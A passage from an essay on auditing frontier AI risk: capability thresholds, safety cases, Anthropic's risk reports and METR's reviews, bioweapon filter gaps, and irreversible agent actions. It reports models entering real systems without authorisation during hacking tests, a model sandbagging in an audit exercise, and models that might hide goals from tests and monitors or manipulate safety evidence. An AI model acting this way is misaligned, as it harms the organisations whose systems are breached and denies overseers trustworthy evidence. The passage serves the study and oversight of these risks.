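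Even a numerical threshold can be difficult to apply. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if, among other possibilities, AI plausibly doubles the normal rate of progress. If the normal rate is a ninefold gain per year, doubling it means making two years' gains in one year, which is an 81-fold gain. The company revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and says it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

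The best argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test for them before anyone is hurt. The developer can remove a model's refusals and see what the model knows, but can't observe how many terrorists will try to use it next year. A model that lacks an ability also can't cause harm that depends on that ability, however badly it behaves or however many criminals use it. Developers have begun to consider other factors too. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and what it can access. Google DeepMind considers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities when it judges risks from misalignment.

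This defence justifies using capability to decide when a developer must investigate a risk, but not to decide whether the risk is acceptable, since that also depends on the safeguards, the users and the model's behaviour.

### Whether developers are too confident

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, says developers are unreasonably confident that they can recognise dangerous models and control them in time. Its researchers argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. OpenAI partly agrees, and treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

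The Hugging Face incident supports MIRI's charge. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke in, which OpenAI's chief scientist attributed to the company underestimating what the model could do. A framework that requires stronger safeguards for higher estimates of ability fails in this way when the estimate is too low. The problem could get worse as models do more of the risk assessment. Anthropic warns that a model able to automate research might manipulate the evidence about its own safety.

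Developers can reply that they now claim less than MIRI suggests. Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out Critical abilities. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and so is not fixed.

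That answers the charge that developers promise perfect safety, but they still have to be confident enough to go ahead. They can rely less on that confidence by allowing time to discover a mistake. In a passage quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), Amodei promises that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out one Critical ability in Astra, then took 25 days to conclude that the model had it.

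## Safety cases and risk reports: arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer that releases a dangerous model behind safeguards is claiming that the residual risk, the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, is acceptable. A safety case is the developer's written argument for that claim, set out so that someone else can check it. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because a company could obey every design rule without asking whether its whole system was safe.

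In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed using safety cases for the most capable AI systems. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for weaknesses, and a board or regulator uses the result to decide whether to allow the release. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

### Building the argument

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope. For the hypothetical chatbot, the top claim might be "For the next six months, the chatbot is acceptably safe against misuse for biological weapons when people use it through the company's app with its filter on." The scope is the six-month period, the app and the filter. If the company published the model's weights, it would need a new case.

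The objective defines "acceptably safe". For example, it might be to keep the chance that the chatbot's advice leads to a biological attack at or below 1 in 100,000 a year. The developer then breaks the top claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and answers the most serious doubts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot gets at most a million dangerous requests a year | Counts from an automated filter | The filter may miss disguised requests | Staff read a random sample of the other chats |
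| It answers at most 1 in 100,000 of them | 300,000 test requests with no dangerous answer | Attackers may find a wording that the tests lacked | A red team searches every week, and the company repairs what it finds |
| At most one answer in a million leads to an attack | Biologists' estimates for each step of an attack | The biologists may share a mistaken assumption | The developer uses the most pessimistic estimate |

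If all three sub-claims hold, the chatbot gives at most 10 dangerous answers a year and meets the objective. But the evidence for some sub-claims is stronger than for others. A random sample of chats can show roughly how many requests the filter misses, whereas weekly red teaming can't establish that no working prompt remains. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim, which would help a reviewer find the weakest one.

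A developer can argue that a less capable model could not cause the harm even if it tried. A low score on a capability test isn't enough to show this. The developer also has to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release, which may only be an assumption in the safety framework.

### Who decides what "acceptably safe" means

The three sub-claims are about facts. The objective sets how much risk is tolerable, so changing it can reverse the verdict even if the evidence stays the same. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a 1 in 10 million or greater chance of happening each year. If an attack would kill that many, the chatbot's permitted risk is 100 times too high by that standard. To meet it, the chatbot could give no more than about one dangerous answer every 10 years, and 300,000 clean tests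 would be far too few to confirm that.

A nuclear operator can get a figure for tolerable risk from its regulator, but AI developers have mostly written their own objectives, in words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable". A developer can meet such an objective just by deciding to accept the risk.

### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Safety cases are usually recommended for AI because industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them, but that reason doesn't hold if AI developers do something different. Even for those industries, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

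The most important omission is the early part of a system's life. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when they start the design, and update it until the system is retired. Many AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test planes haven't crashed. A fuller case for the chatbot would cover whether to keep dangerous biology out of its training and how the company is organised to deal with problems. Such evidence matters most for failures too rare for testing to rule out.

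They also criticise AI researchers who go straight from a claim to the evidence. One published example does this with the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if someone explains why a dangerous model would have scored higher.

Engineers call a bad safety case "paper safety", meaning a bureaucratic exercise that approves what people have already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues don't think AI researchers intend to do this, but worry that they could end up doing it.

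### How Anthropic reached "very low"

Anthropic has published the fullest arguments of this kind in the risk reports that its safety framework requires every three to six months. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including any that only its staff use, and gives four ratings.

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
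| Automated research | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Sabotage here means that a model misuses its access inside an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying safety research. Anthropic based this rating on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time:

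- Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Its tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- It is too weak at hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do much harm without setting off the company's safeguards.

To support the claim about hiding, Anthropic cited exercises in which it had given models bad behaviour and then tried to find it. In one of them, an automated auditor found the problem without human help in 7 out of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was a model that deliberately underperformed on research in a way that looked like ordinary weakness. The exercises used models older than Opus 4.6.

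Anthropic then considered eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and judged how much each protection helped. For example, it judged that the model's lack of motive gave strong protection against constant underperformance on safety research, and that monitoring gave weak protection.

Anthropic wrote that no single claim about the model's goals was enough, and that the risk could rise substantially if any main part of the argument changed. These parts resemble the layers in the audit risk model, and one cause can defeat several of them. If Opus 4.6 can hide its goals, the clean test results are weak evidence, and it may hide them from the monitors too. Earlier Claude models also did some of the testing and monitoring, and they might share the flaws of Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it unlikely that they would conceal problems with Opus 4.6, partly because staff had spent tens of hours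 reading transcripts themselves.

Anthropic did not put a probability next to any of the four ratings. On automated research, it said it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. When choosing which dangers to study, it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and at other times reasons informally. A reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, expected deaths would be 1,000 a year at the first probability and one a year at the second.

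Anthropic came closest to giving a figure when it gave priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about 50 percent or more. This threshold is relative, and it measures how bad successful sabotage would be, but not how likely it is.

After rating the risks, Anthropic cites benefits to explain why it should continue. They don't lower the ratings. In February it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because a company at the frontier can promote beneficial uses of AI, show that safety practices are workable and inform governments about the risks. It gave examples, such as discounts of 70 to 75 percent for non-profits, but did not add up the benefits or compare them with a figure for the risk.

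Anthropic expects to rely more on this argument if the risks rise. That would give benefits a larger role than they have under the UK's nuclear limits, where no benefit can justify a risk above the upper figure. The argument also depends on the value of Anthropic's position in the industry, which the company is poorly placed to judge impartially.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

In an April update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

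Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them on the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August.

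The fourth incident happened in January, when an early version of Opus 4.6 entered a real system. Anthropic had not yet noticed this when it said in its February report that it had detected no incident that might stem from a seriously misaligned goal. The model may have believed it was in a simulation, so the incident doesn't prove that it had a bad goal, but it does weaken an argument that relies on nobody having seen warning signs. After finding the incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

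Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a more detailed argument about misalignment, with eight main claims. It separates threats that Anthropic could reverse from those it could not. If a model had a severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere, Anthropic says only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies heavily on one claim, that such a misalignment is very unlikely to exist. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic's arguments about automated research and weapons are less formal.

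Axios reports that Anthropic had no plan to release a more powerful internal model, "Model 2", but was not slowing development broadly. Readers could tell from the higher rating that the risk had grown, but not how much more it could grow before Anthropic would consider it unacceptable, because "low" doesn't correspond to a stated limit.

The August report also downgraded the company's February verdict on biological weapons, as The Next Web reported. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming information it could have kept private. His favourable view assumes that the company isn't leaving out the most alarming information.

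### What outside reviewers could check

In May 2026 METR published a review of the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to determine whether Opus 4.6 had the abilities of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic had decided it could rule out those abilities. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and reported that none of them thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

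METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, the formula for clean tests would allow for up to 17 percent of all staff saying yes. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it can do all of the work.

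METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any major field had provided better evidence since the model's release. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. A financial auditor similarly disclaims an opinion when there is too little evidence to judge the accounts, even though the accounts may be correct.

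METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply.

METR had less evidence when it reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove any passage or veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions, but an auditor whose client can suppress the opinion isn't independent in the way investors expect. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

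### OpenAI's plan for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that begin during training. It wants developers to be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The documents don't have to be full safety cases yet, because OpenAI still treats those as an aspiration.

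Bu Shuqing, a journalist at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). The training team explains how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, contain it in a secure environment and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

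Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines the safety case. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument. OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published them.

The guidelines partly answer the objection that AI safety cases start too late. They also make it easier to stop than OpenAI's safety framework does, because that framework lets company leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. But each reviewer still has to decide how much risk justifies a veto, and all the reviewers are OpenAI executives.

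### Whether safety cases come too early

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are trying to verify claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI before there is much to verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to take control, and a developer may have trained its model to do well on existing tests. Companies' claims are therefore too vague for anyone to prove or disprove.

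Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could draw their own conclusions. Outsiders could also tell which investigators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they examine. Few of these benefits would follow if an auditor reported only a verdict.

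METR's May review suggests that the two kinds of work can be done together. METR found faults in Anthropic's argument even though the science was immature, and it recommended better surveys and other sources of evidence.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a stronger objection, to proposals under which a company may deploy a model only if auditors accept its safety case, and must otherwise halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement calls that companies could easily dispute, under heavy pressure to let AI development continue. Westover expects them to give dangerous models "a stamp of approval".

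Westover adds that a check on deployment comes too late to prevent some harms, because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the method for building it, before the company deploys anything. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by starting in training, but a safety case for one model doesn't establish how fast the company as a whole should develop AI.

As a stopgap, Westover would prefer simpler restrictions on the use of AI for AI research, such as a ban on using models less than six months old or a cap on computing power. An auditor could check a model's age or a computing budget much more easily than the claim that a model has no dangerous goals. But being six months old doesn't make a model safe, and someone would still have to decide when to lift the restrictions. Westover accepts that this requires a better science of risk assessment.

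Safety cases can help build that science, because a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. Because Anthropic had said how much it relied on the survey, METR could show that the survey was weak. A developer that announced only that its model was safe would have given METR much less to examine.

Westover's main objection also depends on who reviews the case. Reviewers who presume that a model is unsafe should refuse every dangerous model if nobody can make a convincing case for one. Westover predicts that they would approve some anyway, which is plausible if they answer to the developer. It is less plausible if the developer can't overrule or dismiss them and they are free to say that the evidence is inadequate. METR said in May that the evidence was inadequate, but by then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months.

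## Bioweapon assistance: what counts as a failure, and how to judge a safeguard that was off

Anthropic's argument about biological weapons had a fault that no reader could have spotted, unlike its February argument about automated research, where METR could find the weakness by reading it. Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible" for known weapons relied partly on filters that block dangerous answers, but those filters had been off for some 50,000 contractors since the previous May, and Anthropic had not noticed. When it later checked the conversations, it found no clear misuse. Whether the lapse was still serious depends first on what counts as a failure.

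### One answer, a whole project or a way around the safeguards

The earlier examples counted single harmful answers, because an auditor can count them and a filter can block them. But building a weapon takes many steps, and most single answers would bring a person little closer to finishing. Anthropic thinks meaningful help takes repeated interaction over weeks, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). On that view, the failure is sustained help with a whole project. A chatbot could give such help by answering a series of requests that each look harmless, which is one reason Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models.

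Anthropic worries most about techniques that reliably get around its safeguards and produce detailed, accurate answers to most of the questions in a field. Such a technique helps its user with the whole project, and other people can copy it.

The tolerable rate depends greatly on which of these units we use. The table uses the earlier limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the biological pathway, and the chances in its second column are invented.

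| What counts as one failure | Chance that it ends in catastrophe | What the limit allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One harmful answer | 1 in 1 million | 10 answers a year |
| Help with one person's whole project | 1 in 1,000 | 1 project every 100 years |
| A way around the safeguards that stays open for a year and helps 10 such people | 1 in 100 | About 9 hours a year |

These limits are alternatives, since an auditor who allowed errors up to all three would use the same allowance three times. The last limit is a length of time because the longer a way around the safeguards stays open, the more people can use it. A developer that pays outsiders to find weaknesses should expect them to find some, and a limit in hours rewards the developer for finding and fixing them quickly.

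Mowshowitz agrees that long interactions are probably more dangerous than short ones but thinks a single exchange could still provide substantial uplift. Someone might lack only one piece of knowledge, and one in a million is far too low a figure for the answer that supplies it. Anthropic replies that current models' poor strategic judgement limits what anyone could get from one exchange. Mowshowitz objects that the missing piece may have nothing to do with strategy.

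It can also be hard to tell whether a request is part of a weapons project. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes how Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. Some scientists do propose research of this kind openly.

An auditor can still start with single answers, because they are the easiest to test, and then find out what each success leads to. If the same approach also works on the next 20 questions, it is a dependable way around the chatbot's safeguards, and the auditor should apply the nine-hour limit instead of the 10-answer limit.

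### What uplift studies measure

Uplift studies could replace some of the invented probabilities with evidence. In a controlled study, researchers give people of similar skill the same task, let half use a model, restrict the rest to ordinary tools such as web searches, and compare how many in each group succeed. For safety, the task has to be a harmless substitute for the dangerous one.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. If 10 people in a group of 100 would succeed without a model, that ratio implies about 14 would succeed with one. Even if the model had no effect, two groups of that size would differ by four or more roughly 4 times in 10, so a study has to be much larger to detect an effect this small.

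Mowshowitz isn't very worried by a figure like 1.42, because AI speeds up almost all mental work. An uplift of 10 times or more would be alarming, and so would a model that let people do something they otherwise couldn't do at all. A ratio is a poor measure of that second danger. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds and two people with the model do, the ratio is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. A better measure for an auditor is the number of extra successes, which is four per hundred in the first example and two per hundred in the second. The second result may matter more if novices previously couldn't do the task at all.

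Anthropic also considers how well its models do typical biological work, how they compare with experts, and what experts think of them. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic tries to judge uplift from real cases of misuse by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of what an attacker did. These cases involve real attackers, unlike a trial with volunteers, but they have no comparison group and leave out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

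Uplift is also only one part of the risk. In its August report, Anthropic estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group attempts a new biological weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. It treated an overall risk of 1 in 50 per decade as the high end and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000, a 400-fold range. Mowshowitz thinks several of these inputs are too low and distrusts arguments that multiply a series of unlikely events. A better uplift study might show an auditor whether a model multiplies success by 1.4 or by 2, but that would remove very little of the uncertainty in the overall risk.

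Developers can also change how much uplift counts as too much. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may already provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

### Safeguards that fail together

Because no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers use several. They train the model to refuse, limit who can use it, filter conversations as they happen, look for suspicious ones afterwards, and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic's February report also lists controls to prevent theft of its models.

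It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of these layers. Suppose a model fails to refuse 1 dangerous request in 10, a filter misses 1 in 100, and monitoring misses 1 in 10. If the failures are unrelated, only 1 request in 10,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that a setting turns off both the filter and the monitoring for 1 percent of the traffic. There, the model's own refusals are the only protection left, and 1 dangerous request in 10 succeeds. The overall rate is

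0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, which is 11 times the figure from multiplication. About 90 percent of all the failures now come from 1 percent of the traffic. If the developer spent a year making the filter 10 times better, the overall rate would fall by only 8 percent, because the filter is off where most of the failures happen.

Red teams could easily miss this. A team that attacks the public chatbot sees only traffic with the filter on, and would correctly report that the filter works well. If someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's filters, Mowshowitz would think it quite likely that they had found a route without filters, rather than a way past them.

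Developers have good reasons to turn filters off for some people. A vaccine researcher may need answers that a filter would block, and Anthropic gives some users access to models without these restrictions. False alarms affect ordinary users too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a filter to block far fewer harmless biology questions while still generally catching the harmful ones. But each exemption leaves some traffic with fewer safeguards, so an auditor needs a complete list of exemptions before any overall miss rate is very informative.

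The layers also act at different times. The NC Treasurer, North Carolina's state finance office, gives the example of a company that protects its inventory with security devices and also counts it regularly. The count doesn't prevent theft, but it keeps the accounts correct because the company records what is missing. Monitoring a chatbot after the fact has a similar limit. It can stop a project that takes weeks if the developer bans the user in the first few days, but it can't take back a decisive answer. Banning also depends on monitoring, since a developer won't ban an account it has no reason to suspect.

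### Eleven months without filters

AI developers pay contractors to converse with their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic hires many of these contractors through outside vendors. The Next Web gives the fullest account of what went wrong on the platforms they used. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking filters for biological content in May 2025, but the filters did not run on any traffic through these platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

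The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so a dangerous conversation would have raised no alert and reached no reviewer. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the individuals or small groups with limited resources in Anthropic's category for known weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

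The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic discovered the gap. The gap ended in the same month that Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a separate incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, also without the biological filters. Anthropic contained that incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

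To find out whether anyone had exploited the missing filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biological content in every message people sent during the 11 months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the transcripts | Number | What staff read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Contractors doing deliberate red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
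| Other contractors | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors. It is much less reassuring about someone who took a red-teaming job to get the answers, which is the route Anthropic identified. Staff read only 30 of the red-teaming group's 378 transcripts. If one of the 378 came from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 had a 92 percent chance of missing it. Staff who did read it might not have recognised it, because everyone in the group was asking dangerous questions as part of the job.

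Short conversations also provide limited reassurance. If real uplift takes weeks of repeated help, an attacker might spread the work over dozens of short conversations, none of them alarming alone. A reviewer would have to examine each person's conversations together to catch this. The search depended on one automated judge. According to the security blogger's commentary, the review covered retained transcripts, so it could not include any that Anthropic had not kept.

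Anthropic corrected its February report, which had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It now says the risk in February was "low" rather than "very low". According to Mowshowitz's summary, its August rating for biological weapons was also low but not negligible. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it think there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks these possible unknown issues are the right thing to worry about most, and criticises how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

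Outsiders have had little chance to test these conclusions. When the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review, and the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October dealt with misalignment.

### How financial auditors judge a broken control

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls over financial reporting, has a rule for a control that failed without causing a known error. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, and a company with even one cannot describe its controls as effective.

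The severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the controls will miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one occurred. Suppose the manufacturer's software stopped requiring approval for payments to new suppliers, and $60 million went out over 11 months before anyone noticed. Even if every payment was genuine and the accounts are correct, the auditor can still find a material weakness, because $60 million was exposed to error or fraud and materiality is $5 million.

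The PCAOB lists factors for judging the possibility, such as how attractive the asset is to thieves, whether controls depend on one another, and how several deficiencies interact. The auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on it, which makes the rule easier to apply to biological weapons than a numerical risk limit. Another control can compensate for the broken one, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. The auditor also asks whether the deficiency would stop prudent officials from concluding that they had reasonable assurance. Having to restate earlier accounts to correct a material misstatement is an indicator of a material weakness.

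The standard applies at a particular date, so a control that was broken in February but fixed by the end of the year need not count against the company's year-end controls, provided the auditor has enough evidence that the repair works.

### Whether the gap was material

To apply this rule to Anthropic, an auditor has to decide what is equivalent to a material misstatement. Sustained help to someone who intends to build a weapon is a better equivalent than a single harmful answer. If one answer were enough, the gap was almost certainly material, because contractors had ample opportunity to get one in 133 million exchanges. That standard is too strict to be useful, since red-teamers try to get harmful answers as part of their work.

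The case against materiality starts with how rare such people are. One of them would have had to be among the contractors, notice that the filters were off, and exploit the gap for weeks. There is no sign that anyone outside knew about it, so an attacker had no particular reason to seek out this work. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so the filters were not the only protection. The corrected rating moved by one step and remained low. An auditor might conclude that misuse was conceivable but not reasonably possible.

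The clean review is useful evidence, but weaker than it appears. Under AS 2201, the absence of known harm doesn't settle whether a weakness was material, but it can be evidence of how likely harm was. Even if the review would have caught every attacker and found none among 50,000 people, by the formula for clean tests the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17,000, which would mean three attackers in the next 50,000 people.

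On the other side, the filters were absent from an entire channel, and the same flag disabled the logging that should have revealed their absence. Vendors' screening was too weak to compensate, and the model's own refusals probably were too, since Anthropic had added the filters to avoid relying on refusals alone for its more capable models. Interest in misuse was also real. The attempts at dangerous biological research in the Anthropic threat report date from December 2025 to August 2026, a period that overlaps with the gap, though nothing connects them to contractors. The incident with the stolen key involved the same platforms and the same missing filters. Anthropic also had to correct its published rating, much as a company restates its accounts.

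The disagreement is about how unlikely an attacker must be before the possibility no longer counts as reasonable. Under the table's invented figures, sustained help to one attacker carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If there were even a 1 percent chance that the 50,000 contractors included an attacker, the gap would use up the whole yearly allowance of 1 in 100,000. In an ordinary audit, a 1 percent chance of a misstatement might well be too small to count as a reasonable possibility. When the result could be a catastrophe, a 1 percent chance is hard to dismiss, and nobody who relied on vendors' screening could have ruled it out.

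This is better judged to have been a material weakness in February 2026. A prudent official who knew that the filters and their alarms were both off for 50,000 poorly screened people would not have had reasonable assurance that the safeguards worked, and would not have published a rating that assumed they did. The gap also fits the description of a dependable way around the safeguards, although only a limited group could use it. It lasted 11 months, which is a long time compared with an allowance of nine hours a year, even after a generous reduction for the size of that group.

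Anthropic had closed the gap by 15 July, the end of the period that the August report covers, so an auditor giving an opinion for that date would have to examine what remained. The auditor should be able to test the repair easily by sending harmless trigger messages through the contractor platforms and checking that the filter blocks and records them. Resolving Anthropic's doubt about similar gaps would be harder, because the auditor would need to trace every route to the models, find each setting that can disable a filter, and check that an alarm goes off when one does. If Anthropic restricted that work, AS 2201 would require the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw, even if every filter the auditor had tested was working.

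## Irreversible actions by AI agents

An AI agent can do harm directly by deleting files, sending messages or running programs, whereas a contractor who used Claude without filters would still have had to build the weapon.

### Why there is no correcting entry

When an accountant finds a sale recorded in December that belongs in January, they make a correcting entry, a new line in the ledger that reverses the wrong one. Only the record of the sale was wrong, so correcting it removes the misstatement. An AI agent's mistake often changes the world as well as the records, so correcting the records may not undo it.

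If an agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's scans, a log may list the deleted files, but nobody can rebuild the scans from it. If an agent publishes a company's secret formula, the company can take the page down but may never learn who copied it. And if an agent enters another organisation's systems, its operator doesn't control the repair. The victim has to work out what the agent read or changed, replace every password the agent might have seen, and perhaps rebuild machines that nobody trusts.

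### Degrees of reversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects in time to prevent the harm. Many actions fall short of that.

| Degree | Example | What it takes to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Editing a document that keeps old versions | The operator restores the old version |
| Reversible at a cost | Deleting a database that has a backup from last night | Staff restore the backup and re-enter a day's work |
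| Reversible for a limited time | Exposing a password | Someone changes it before a thief uses it |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy, revealing a secret formula, releasing toxic gas | Nothing undoes the harm |

Deleting a file could belong in the second row or the last, depending on whether a working backup exists. An auditor therefore has to classify each action together with its setting. Developers can move actions up the table, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

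Most mishaps users report are recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Of these, 40.7 percent involved no real damage, 38.1 percent involved a recoverable loss, and 17.1 percent involved a loss whose recovery had a real cost. Only 3.4 percent involved irreversible or critical harm. An AI classifier assigned these grades to unverified reports, and people probably don't post about agents that worked, so the figures don't measure how often agents go wrong.

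The project's write-up, also titled *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, puts the worst losses in the thousands of dollars and argues that they are small because people still give these models small jobs. If so, the losses could become much larger while the shares in each grade stay the same.

### Limiting actions instead of counting errors

An auditor who counts bad outcomes learns about an irreversible one too late to help. Limits have to be set beforehand on what an agent can do, who must approve it and how quickly someone can stop it. The chemical company could remove the agent's control of the valve, or let the agent ask an engineer to open it. An auditor can test such limits before anything goes wrong by telling an agent in a copy of the system to attempt a forbidden action and checking that it can't.

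Let *N* be the number of actions a day, *v* the share that could be irreversible, *w* the share of those that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong ones that approvers catch. The expected number of irreversible errors a day is

*E* = *N* × *v* × *w* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10,000 are irreversible, and 1 in 10,000 of the irreversible actions is wrong. Without human approval, the company should expect one irreversible error a day, even though its agents get 99.99 percent of these actions right. If people review all 10,000 and catch 99 percent of the wrong ones, the company should expect one irreversible error every 100 days.

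Approving 10,000 requests at a minute each takes 167 hours, a full eight-hour day for about 21 people. Each person would see 480 requests a day and come across a wrong one about once every 21 working days. Someone who has approved thousands of correct requests in a row may well stop reading them closely.

| Approval | Wrong actions missed | Irreversible errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
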